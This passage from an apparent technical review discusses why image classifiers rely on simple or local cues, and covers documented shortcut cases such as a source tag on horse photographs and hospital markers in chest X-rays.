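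When the label instead depended on the first, middle and last digits, the fully connected network did much better on short rows, and all three networks did badly on long ones. But the convolutional network had only one hidden layer, with filters three digits wide. If the relevant digits are further apart than that, the network cannot represent the rule, because its score is a sum of terms that each depend on only three neighbouring digits. A diameter-limited perceptron cannot recognise connectedness for the same reason. The result therefore gives no evidence about how well deeper convolutional networks learn long-range rules.

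*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) compares convolutional and fully connected networks by how many training examples they need. In its experiments, small three-layer convolutional networks consistently generalised better than fully connected ones.

These results explain why convolutional networks are good at learning local patterns. They are also consistent with networks preferring local cues, but they don't explain that preference, because the theorem doesn't cover images that either a local rule or a global rule could classify correctly.

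### Networks that rely on the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, gave networks a choice between rules of different complexity. They built artificial data from numerical features. In a linear feature, one threshold separates the two classes. In a slab feature, the classes alternate:

```
linear     - - - - - - - - | + + + + + + + +

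5 slabs    - - - | + + + | - - - | + + + | - - -
```

"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" defines the simplicity of a feature as the fewest linear pieces a classifier needs to reach the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, and a feature with five slabs needs four.

One data set had a linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values across examples so that it no longer predicted the label. Shuffling all the slab features did not change the network's answers, but shuffling the linear feature alone reduced its accuracy to chance. This was true of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. When the researchers removed the linear feature before training, the networks learned to use the slab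 features and reached 100 per cent accuracy. Ordinary training could therefore find the more complex rule, but did not when a simpler one was available.

Networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less predictive than the others. In another data set, the linear feature had an uninformative value close to zero for 10 per cent of the examples, so a classifier using it alone could reach only 95 per cent accuracy. The other features had seven slabs and predicted the label perfectly. Fully connected networks reached between 94.0 and 94.9 per cent on new examples, and randomising the linear feature again reduced them to chance. They reached 98.4 to 99.9 per cent on the training examples, presumably because they memorised many of those with an uninformative linear feature instead of learning the slabs. A search over learning rates and other training settings did not fix the problem,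 though Shah and colleagues note that other settings or variants of the method might.

They also tested standard image networks, including ResNet-50. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a photograph of a car or a truck in its bottom half, with 0 always above a car and 1 always above a truck. The networks relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photographs made no difference. One of the networks, GoogLeNet, distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when it was trained on the photographs alone.

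Shah and colleagues support these experiments with a theorem about a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear feature, one three-slab feature and d − 2 noise features. After a few training steps, the network's weights for the linear feature are roughly √d times as large as those for the slab feature. This is true even if the linear feature separates the classes by a much smaller distance than the slab feature does. Relying on such a feature makes the network easier to fool with a small change to the input. In the experiments, neither adversarial training nor combining several networks got the networks to use the complex features.

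In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) propose a definition of a feature and establish simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer. They note that earlier researchers had demonstrated the bias on partly artificial data because no general, rigorous definition existed.

The experiments are good evidence that a network can ignore a useful cue once it has a simpler one. This would explain texture preference if texture were the simpler cue in photographs. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that misleading cues tend to be simple, but their definition of simplicity is hard to apply to a cat's fur or outline.

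### Simple statistics of photographs

Some properties of photographs have an exact order of complexity. The first-order statistics of a class of images include the average value of each pixel. The second-order statistics include the covariances, which measure how each pair of pixels varies together, and higher orders involve three or more pixels. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) tested whether networks learn to use these statistics in that order.

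In one study, researchers trained networks on ordinary photographs and tested them repeatedly during training on two other kinds of images. The first were photographs of one class, such as aeroplanes, changed just enough that their averages and covariances matched those of another class, such as cats. A network that relies on these statistics should label these aeroplanes "cat". The second were generated images that had the right averages and covariances for a class but were otherwise as random as possible. On CIFAR-10, these generated images looked nothing like the objects.

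Early in training, the networks responded to the simple statistics. When only first-order statistics had changed, the networks assigned the most images to the new class after about 512 training steps. When the covariances had changed too, the share for ConvNeXt V2 rose to over 40 per cent after 1,024 steps, or fewer than three passes through the training photographs. Guessing would give 10 per cent. The effect later faded, and by the end of the 65,536 steps accuracy on the artificial images had often fallen below chance. Network size made little difference.

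This fits the idea that networks learn simple rules first, but it is weak evidence about local cues. The covariances cover every pair of pixels, however far apart, so they can reflect the broad layout of a scene, such as a bright sky above dark ground. The pattern also appeared in Swin V2, a transformer, so it isn't specific to convolution. The networks later stopped responding to these statistics in the same way, so the statistics' early importance cannot explain what a fully trained network relies on. Shah and colleagues' networks may have kept relying on the simple feature because it solved nearly the whole task, whereas averages and covariances are not enough to classify photographs accurately.

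### Reading shape and texture from inner layers

Researchers can track shape and texture more directly by training a small separate classifier, called a decoder, to identify them from the features in a frozen network's inner layers.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested how well shape, texture and colour could be decoded from AlexNet and ResNet-50 before and after training. They used 100,000 images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. Decoders could identify all three properties well above chance even in untrained networks, whose filters are random. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Training a network to name one property made that property easier to decode and usually made the others harder, though accuracy on them stayed above chance.

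The researchers then trained networks on images in which two properties each perfectly predicted the label. The trained networks represented colour much better than shape, and shape much better than texture, which was also the order before training. Sometimes the property that a network represented less well was even harder to decode than in an untrained network.

The preference for shape over texture is the opposite of what cue-conflict tests find in networks trained on ImageNet, and Kayyam's small networks also followed the texture. So texture is not always the easier feature for a convolutional network. The result depends on which textures and shapes the researchers choose.

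In another experiment, which used 32-bit inputs instead of images, Hermann and Lampinen tested whether networks would rely on an easier feature even when a harder one predicted the label more accurately. The easy feature, which a linear classifier could find, depended on the first 16 bits, and the hard feature, which required a parity calculation, depended on the other 16. The hard feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time, but a five-layer network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80 per cent of the time.

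*Shape or Texture* estimates how many of the 2,048 features in a network's final set represent shape and how many represent texture. The researchers repainted photographs with different textures and formed pairs of images that shared either an object or a texture. A feature counts towards shape if it has similar values for both images in pairs that share an object, and towards texture if it does so for pairs that share a texture.

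| Network | Features for shape | Features for texture |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on photographs | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet-50, trained on stylised images | 536 | 477 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 284 | 825 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 276 | 841 |

The ranking is plausible, but the numbers come from a formula that converts the total scores for shape and texture into shares of the 2,048 features, not from counting individual features. Pairs of images that share an object also share its small contours. This is probably why 276 features appear to encode shape in a BagNet with 9-pixel patches, even though that network cannot represent a whole outline.

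The same researchers tested when ResNet-50 acquires information about shape. Every five passes through ImageNet, they trained a new decoder to mark the object's pixels. The decoder's score, which measures overlap with the object's actual region, was 58.0 for an untrained network, 77.1 after ten passes and 79.4 at the end of training. About nine tenths of the improvement therefore came in the first ten of 90 passes, which counts against the simple account that networks learn texture first and shape only much later. However, when the researchers tested decoders on images with altered textures, the network trained on photographs scored only 45.7, so much of what the decoder used to find an object's shape depended on the object's normal texture.

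### Why a network may not use what a decoder finds

Suppose that a network's last layer contains one number t for texture and another number s for shape, and that the score for a class is 3t. A decoder that reads s can identify the shape perfectly, but changing s does not affect the score, because the final classifier gives s zero weight.

Hermann and Lampinen similarly found that decoders could recover the easy feature fairly well even from networks trained on data where it was unrelated to the label. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith could often decode shape from ResNet-50's late features, although the network's classifications mostly matched the texture.

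Decoding can therefore show that a network has kept some information about shape. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers have to change the shape and see whether the network's answer changes. If decoding fails, the information may still be present in a form that the decoder is too simple to read.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily the network can extract it from the input. A network might prefer a feature for either reason, and the researchers constructed data in which they could vary the two independently.

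Each example had two hidden numbers, z₁ and z₂, whose signs both tended to match the label, y = 1 or −1. The predictivity of a feature is the probability that its sign matches:

ρᵢ = P(y = sign zᵢ).

The network did not receive the two numbers directly. It received a list of 100 numbers,

x = a₁z₁w₁ + a₂z₂w₂,

in which w₁ and w₂ are random directions and a₁ and a₂ set how strongly each feature affects the input. Increasing a₁ makes the first feature more available, much as repeating it in many places would. A second way to vary availability was to pass one feature through several random non-linear layers first, so that the network had to undo more steps to recover it.

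Using both features can be the best strategy, so the researchers compared each network with a statistically optimal classifier. They called a network biased if it relied on the more available feature more than the optimal classifier did. When both features were 90 per cent predictive, networks preferred the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, networks preferred the more available feature even when it was less predictive. For example, they were biased towards a feature that was 85 per cent predictive but 64 times as strong in the input as the other. The bias was greater in deeper networks and in those with non-linear units.

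The researchers also derived a condition for this preference in very wide networks with one hidden layer. A linear network has no bias towards the more available feature. A network with rectifiers is more sensitive to the first feature whenever

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂,

where μᵢ is the distance of each class's average from zero and increases with predictivity. For 85 and 90 per cent, μ is 1.04 and 1.28. The less predictive feature should therefore have more influence once it is about 1.24 times as strong as the other. The derivation uses several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative, so it predicts the direction of the bias better than its size.

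To test this on images, the researchers trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. The network relied more on the circle as its size increased. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the network preferred it even if its colour predicted the label less reliably. Both clues were colours, so the preference came from how much of the image each object covered.

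The same happened with photographs of birds against land or water. ResNet-18 relied on the background more than an optimal classifier would, even though the kind of bird predicted the label 99 per cent of the time. It recognised more birds on the wrong background when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour.

### How available texture is in photographs

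The availability of a cue comes closest to explaining why networks rely on local cues, because changing it changed what the networks relied on. Fur or scales repeat over much of an animal's surface, so many positions provide the same evidence, whereas the distinctive parts of an outline take up less space. In the cue-conflict experiments, networks preferred texture less strongly when it no longer filled the background. Hermann and colleagues also cite an experiment in which trained networks followed shape more often as the background texture faded. However, that experiment tested networks after training, so it does not show why they had learned to use texture.

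Covering a large area isn't always enough to make a network prefer a feature. Hermann and Lampinen's textures filled the whole of each shape, and a network could have told them apart within a square of 10×10 pixels, yet their networks preferred shape. Explaining a preference by a feature's availability is circular if the only evidence of availability is that the network ends up using the feature. Decoding from an untrained network avoids this by measuring availability before any learning, and in Hermann and Lampinen's images it correctly predicted which feature the trained network would prefer. None of these studies tested directly whether ImageNet's textures are easier to decode than its shapes before training.

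## Cases in which a classifier learned something other than the intended feature

A classifier can identify an animal by its fur or outline, but it can also use parts of the photograph outside the animal that correlate with the label, such as the ground under its feet or a copyright notice in the corner. Researchers have found classifiers that relied on such cues in wildlife monitoring, standard photograph collections and especially medical imaging.

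### Shortcuts and the intended rule

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. Only some rules give the right answers for the training images, and only some of those also work on new images from the same source. A rule that passes both tests but fails when conditions change is a shortcut. The intended rule uses the feature the designers had in mind and still works when conditions change.

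Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has to tell sheep from goats. The training set has 100 photographs of each. Of the sheep, 98 stand in a meadow and two on rocks, and the reverse is true of the goats. A set of 100 new photographs has the same proportions. In another new set, half of the sheep and half of the goats stand in a meadow.

| Rule | Training photographs | New photographs, same source | New photographs, mixed backgrounds |
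|---|---|---|---|
| Look the photograph up in a stored list, otherwise answer "sheep" | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Meadow means sheep, rocks mean goat | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| Judge by the animal, with a few errors when it is half hidden | 98% | 98% | 98% |

A stored list of photographs works only for the photographs in it. A rule based on the background is a shortcut that scores exactly as well as the intended rule on photographs from the same source.

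Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images of this kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the label. It had relied on position, though it could have used shape or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues write that the design of a convolutional network prevents it from taking this shortcut. That is true of an idealised network that ends in a global average, but real ones can pick up some information about position from the padding at the edges of an image.

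Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on what the designers intended, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. It also depends on which changes to the images somebody has tested, since a classifier that works on new backgrounds may still fail on images from a new camera.

### Underspecification

The equal scores of 98 per cent illustrate a problem that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training source but behave differently in use. Even the random starting weights may determine which of these models training produces. If ten training runs on the sheep and goats all score 98 per cent, six of the networks might rely on the background and four on the animal,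 and a developer could not tell from the test scores which were which.

The two rules would still have similar overall scores on a larger test set from the same source, but breaking down their errors by background could distinguish them. Among 10,000 such photographs, about 200 would show an animal on ground unusual for its kind. The background rule gets all of these wrong, while the intended rule gets about 196 right. This test requires someone to suspect that the classifier uses the background and to record the background of each photograph. The collection must also contain exceptions. If every sheep stood in a meadow and every goat on rocks, no test on photographs from that source could tell the two rules apart.

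### Animals in front of unfamiliar cameras

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured how well a network recognizes the same kinds of animal in new places. They used 57,868 images of 15 classes of animal, taken at 20 places in the American Southwest by camera traps, which are stationary cameras triggered by heat or movement. They trained an Inception-v3 network, pretrained on ImageNet, on photographs taken on even days at ten of these places. They then tested it on photographs taken on odd days at the same ten places and on photographs from nine other places.

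| Percentage of errors | Familiar places | New places |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Photograph cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped, counting a sequence of frames as correct if any frame is | 5.5% | 12.1% |

Moving to a new place more than doubled the error rate in all three rows. The two test sets had a similar mix of species overall, so species mix probably does not explain the difference. Adding more photographs from the same ten places hardly improved accuracy at new places, which was 80.6, 83.0 and 83.4 per cent with a quarter, half and all of the cropped training images. Beery and colleagues estimate that the network needed 20 times as many examples of an animal to do as well in new places as in familiar ones. That figure is rough, because it comes from fitted lines that account for only about a quarter of the variation.

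An external test set, whose images came from a source that supplied no training images, revealed the shortcut here. Such a test measures how much accuracy a model loses but does not identify the cause. Cropping out most of the background, the most obvious possible cause, made the relative increase in errors slightly larger. This does not rule out the background, because the crops still contain some of it, but the places also differ in lighting, camera type and viewing angle. The test would also fail to detect any cue that all 20 places share. *WildIng*, a wildlife-recognition paper from January 2026, combines these photographs with others from the African savanna, a much larger change of scene, and treats the move between regions as an unsolved problem.

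The paper's best-known pictures are three photographs of cows. Clarifai, a commercial service, labelled cattle in a pasture "cow" with 99 per cent confidence, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for either of two photographs of cows at the seaside. These pictures were chosen to make a point, and the camera-trap experiment is much better evidence.

### A source tag in photographs of horses

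Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language, but he was responding to the facial expressions of the people who asked the questions, and could not answer when he did not see their faces (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues found a similar case in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, 2019). About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a photographer's source tag near the bottom left, and almost no other pictures do.

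The classifier that relied on this tag was a Fisher vector classifier, not a convolutional network, although people often cite the case as if it were one. Fisher vector classifiers are an older design related to the bag of local features. This one summarises small patches over the whole image and again over seven smaller areas, so it can register roughly where a feature occurs. The researchers compared it with CaffeNet, the network that had mistaken a leopard-print sofa for a big cat. The two had nearly the same average precision on horses, 80.5 for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6 for CaffeNet.

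The difference appeared in heatmaps made by layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the classifier's score f(x) and passes it back through the layers in shares, until every pixel p has a relevance Rₚ and

Σ Rₚ = f(x).

If a score is 3a + b, with a = 2 and b = 1, the relevance of a is 6 and that of b is 1, which add up to the score of 7. In the horse images, the Fisher vector classifier's relevance was concentrated on the tag, while the network's was on the horse and rider.

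When Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from the horse image, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture "horse". It also recognised boats mainly by the water below them and failed to recognise a shipwreck on dry land as a boat. The network had the advantage of pretraining on ImageNet and was then trained further on the 2012 edition of the photographs instead of the 2007 edition, so the comparison cannot show that convolution protects against reliance on such cues.

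CaffeNet also learned a shortcut, using plain blue strips beside a photograph as evidence for "aeroplane". The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had filled the empty space beside each photograph by repeating its border pixels, which usually produced blue strips for aeroplanes. They missed the shortcut when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes, and noticed it only after a program had grouped similar heatmaps together. Changing how they filled the strips strongly affected the network's output.

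Editing an image tests more directly than a heatmap whether the classifier's answer depends on a cue. But someone has to suspect the cue first, and the edit may leave traces that also affect the answer. Grouping heatmaps helps to find cues to test. It works best when a cue appears in only some of the images and away from the object, and it could easily miss a cue on the object itself.

### Pneumonia models at three hospital systems

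In medicine, a shortcut can make a model look much more accurate than it is. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2 per cent of the NIH images and 1.0 per cent of the Indiana images.

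A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A model can score well on the combined images by identifying the hospital system, without using any information about the lungs. Suppose a model ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. About 92 per cent of the test images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 per cent of those without it came from the NIH. Given one image with pneumonia and one without, the model therefore ranks the pair correctly with probability 0.92 × 0.80 ≈ 0.74. In another 25 per cent of pairs, both images come from the same hospital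 system, and half of those ties count as correct. The total is about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for a model of this kind.

When tested on X-rays from one hospital system at a time, the trained network had an AUC of 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. Its result for Indiana was no worse than these. The combined score was too high because the network could raise it by telling the hospitals apart.

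To test this explanation, the researchers selected training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Each set had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, and 5 per cent of the 20,000 had pneumonia.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
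| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the rates differed between hospitals, the better the networks did on new images from those hospitals and the worse they tended to do on images from elsewhere. When the rates were equal, the networks did almost equally well on both. This is strong evidence that the training data led the networks to use the hospital as a cue.

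A separate network correctly identified the hospital system for more than 99.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have hidden the source, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 were each enough to identify it with at least 95 per cent confidence. Since this network was trained to recognise hospitals, these results do not show which parts of the image the pneumonia network used.

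The test in Indiana also has limits. It included only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the AUC of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The Indiana patients were all outpatients, whereas most Mount Sinai images came from patients too ill to go to the radiology department, and the labelling at Mount Sinai was more liberal. An external test cannot separate the effects of such differences from the effect of a shortcut, so the experiment with selected training sets matters more.

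Testing at a single hospital would not have been reliable either. Another network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its inpatient wards without error. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a network could have used signs of the department to predict pneumonia.

### COVID-19 in chest radiographs

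Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest radiographs with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that in the training sets, all the positive images often came from one source and all the negative images from another. Any difference between the sources then predicts the label perfectly.

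They built a similar collection from 408 positive images, many cut out of scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. A DenseNet-121, a convolutional network used in some of the earlier studies, did very well on held-out images from this collection but lost half of its predictive performance on a second collection, from the Valencia region of Spain. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the first collection also produced a large drop, even though the positive and negative images from Spain came from more similar sources.

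The researchers ruled out two other explanations for the drop. Simpler models had the same problem, so the size of the network did not cause it. Counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it made no difference, so the drop did not come from patients who tested positive but had normal-looking lungs.

Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that contribute most to the output, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left and right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. DeGrave and colleagues then trained generative networks to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative. The networks changed the density of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders. This method reveals what distinguishes the two collections,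 including cues that a classifier may ignore.

The researchers tested two of the cues by editing the images by hand. Swapping the left and right markers between a positive and a negative image changed the classifier's output significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image, where they appeared more often in the positive collection, increased the predicted odds of COVID-19.

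An external test can miss a shortcut that also works on the external images. Patient position was one such shortcut, because it differed between positive and negative images in both collections. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex in images from either collection, which would help them predict the disease wherever it is more common in one sex. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the classifier's performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They inferred this from the half of its performance that disappeared in the external test and from the shortcuts that carried over, but did not measure the share directly.

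### Refried beans, beer and knees

A 2024 study by Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling looked for shortcuts by choosing labels that an X-ray should not reveal. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they trained models on more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study, to predict whether the patient avoided refried beans or beer. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, a statement from the researchers' hospital, calls the accuracy surprising, while *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* calls it moderate for the beans.

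The models probably relied on cues to where each X-ray was taken. In related work, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), a ResNet-18 identified the clinical centre that an image from the same collection came from with over 95 per cent accuracy. Patients differed considerably between the centres, and their eating habits may have differed too. The models could also learn the year an X-ray was taken. When the researchers tried to remove such cues, the models learned others, and Dartmouth Health describes the attempts as only marginally successful.

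Success in predicting an implausible label is a good warning sign, because it cannot come from the intended feature. However, it does not identify the cue the model used, and it is not direct evidence about a model trained on a sensible label, which may have a real sign of disease to use. If a model failed to predict beer drinking, models trained on the same images could still rely on unintended cues, since beer drinking might be equally common at each centre.

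### Models trained without labels

Models trained without labels can also rely on wrong cues, even though they have no labels for those cues to predict, because training still determines which properties of an image they keep. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that the problem is widespread in these models, based on explanation methods derived from layer-wise relevance propagation. Developers often build many applications on one such model, so a single flaw can affect all of them. *SHORTKIT-ML* raises the same concern about pretrained models in medicine.

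An earlier paper, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), studied models that learn what normal images look like and flag unusual ones. It compared heatmaps with pixel-by-pixel marks of the true defects. Every model sometimes flagged an image because of something other than the defect, and each did so in its own way. Combining the models reduced the problem. The comparison requires images with marked defects, and it cannot detect a model that uses the right part of the image for the wrong reason.

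### Masks, subgroups and tests of the data

Researchers can also cover part of an image and test whether the classifier still works. If it can diagnose a lung disease with the lungs hidden, it must be using something else in the image. *Mask of Truth* used this test and found strong evidence of shortcuts in classifiers of chest X-rays, but none in classifiers that detect glaucoma from photographs of the eye. The researchers caution that a network might use the wrong feature within the correct part of the eye, which neither masks nor heatmaps would reveal.

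Comparing subgroups of patients can show whether a classifier relies on something that often accompanies a disease rather than on the disease itself. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays that show the condition also show the tube. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning in Cardiothoracic Imaging* describes a test in which two public algorithms for detecting collapsed lungs performed substantially differently on patients with and without tubes. Testing on X-rays from other hospitals could easily miss this, because hospitals everywhere use such tubes. A warning would be most useful for the patients without tubes.

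Researchers can find a shortcut in a dataset before training a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that respond only to one cue, such as sharpness or contrast, and reports whether they could separate positive from negative COVID-19 images. The networks could do this on COVIDx, a widely available collection, but not on three collections curated by medical professionals. A negative result rules out only the cues that the networks were built to detect.

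Image generation allows more complicated edits. *RoentMod* adds signs of one disease to a normal chest X-ray, so researchers can check whether a classifier also raises its estimate for other diseases. Several existing models did, though some of these increases may be reasonable because different lung diseases can look alike.

### Why a shortcut need not be a texture

Geirhos and colleagues count reliance on texture as a shortcut, because a network that labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant" has missed the intended feature. But a network that uses a shortcut is not necessarily relying on texture, since many of the cues in these cases are not textures.

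| Cue | Kind of information |
|---|---|
| Source tag on horse photographs | lettering, a local shape in a fixed place |
| Water below boats | surface pattern and colour |
| Metal token on chest X-rays | a small object with a clear outline |
| Height of the collarbones | arrangement of large parts |
| Sharpness and contrast in COVIDx | a property of the whole image |

A classifier with a shape bias of 100 per cent on cue-conflict images could still recognise horses by the lettering of a source tag, or COVID-19 by the position of the shoulders. A classifier that used shoulder position would even be relying on the arrangement of distant parts, which is supposed to be the strength of human vision. Training on stylised images removes the usual link between texture and label, but it would not remove the link between shoulder position and label.

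These cases support the claim that a classifier can pass its test without learning the intended feature. They add little to the evidence that convolutional networks prefer texture, and they do not show a limit on what such networks can represent. The pneumonia network had the same architecture in all five selected training sets, and its advantage on the two familiar hospitals disappeared when pneumonia was equally common at both.
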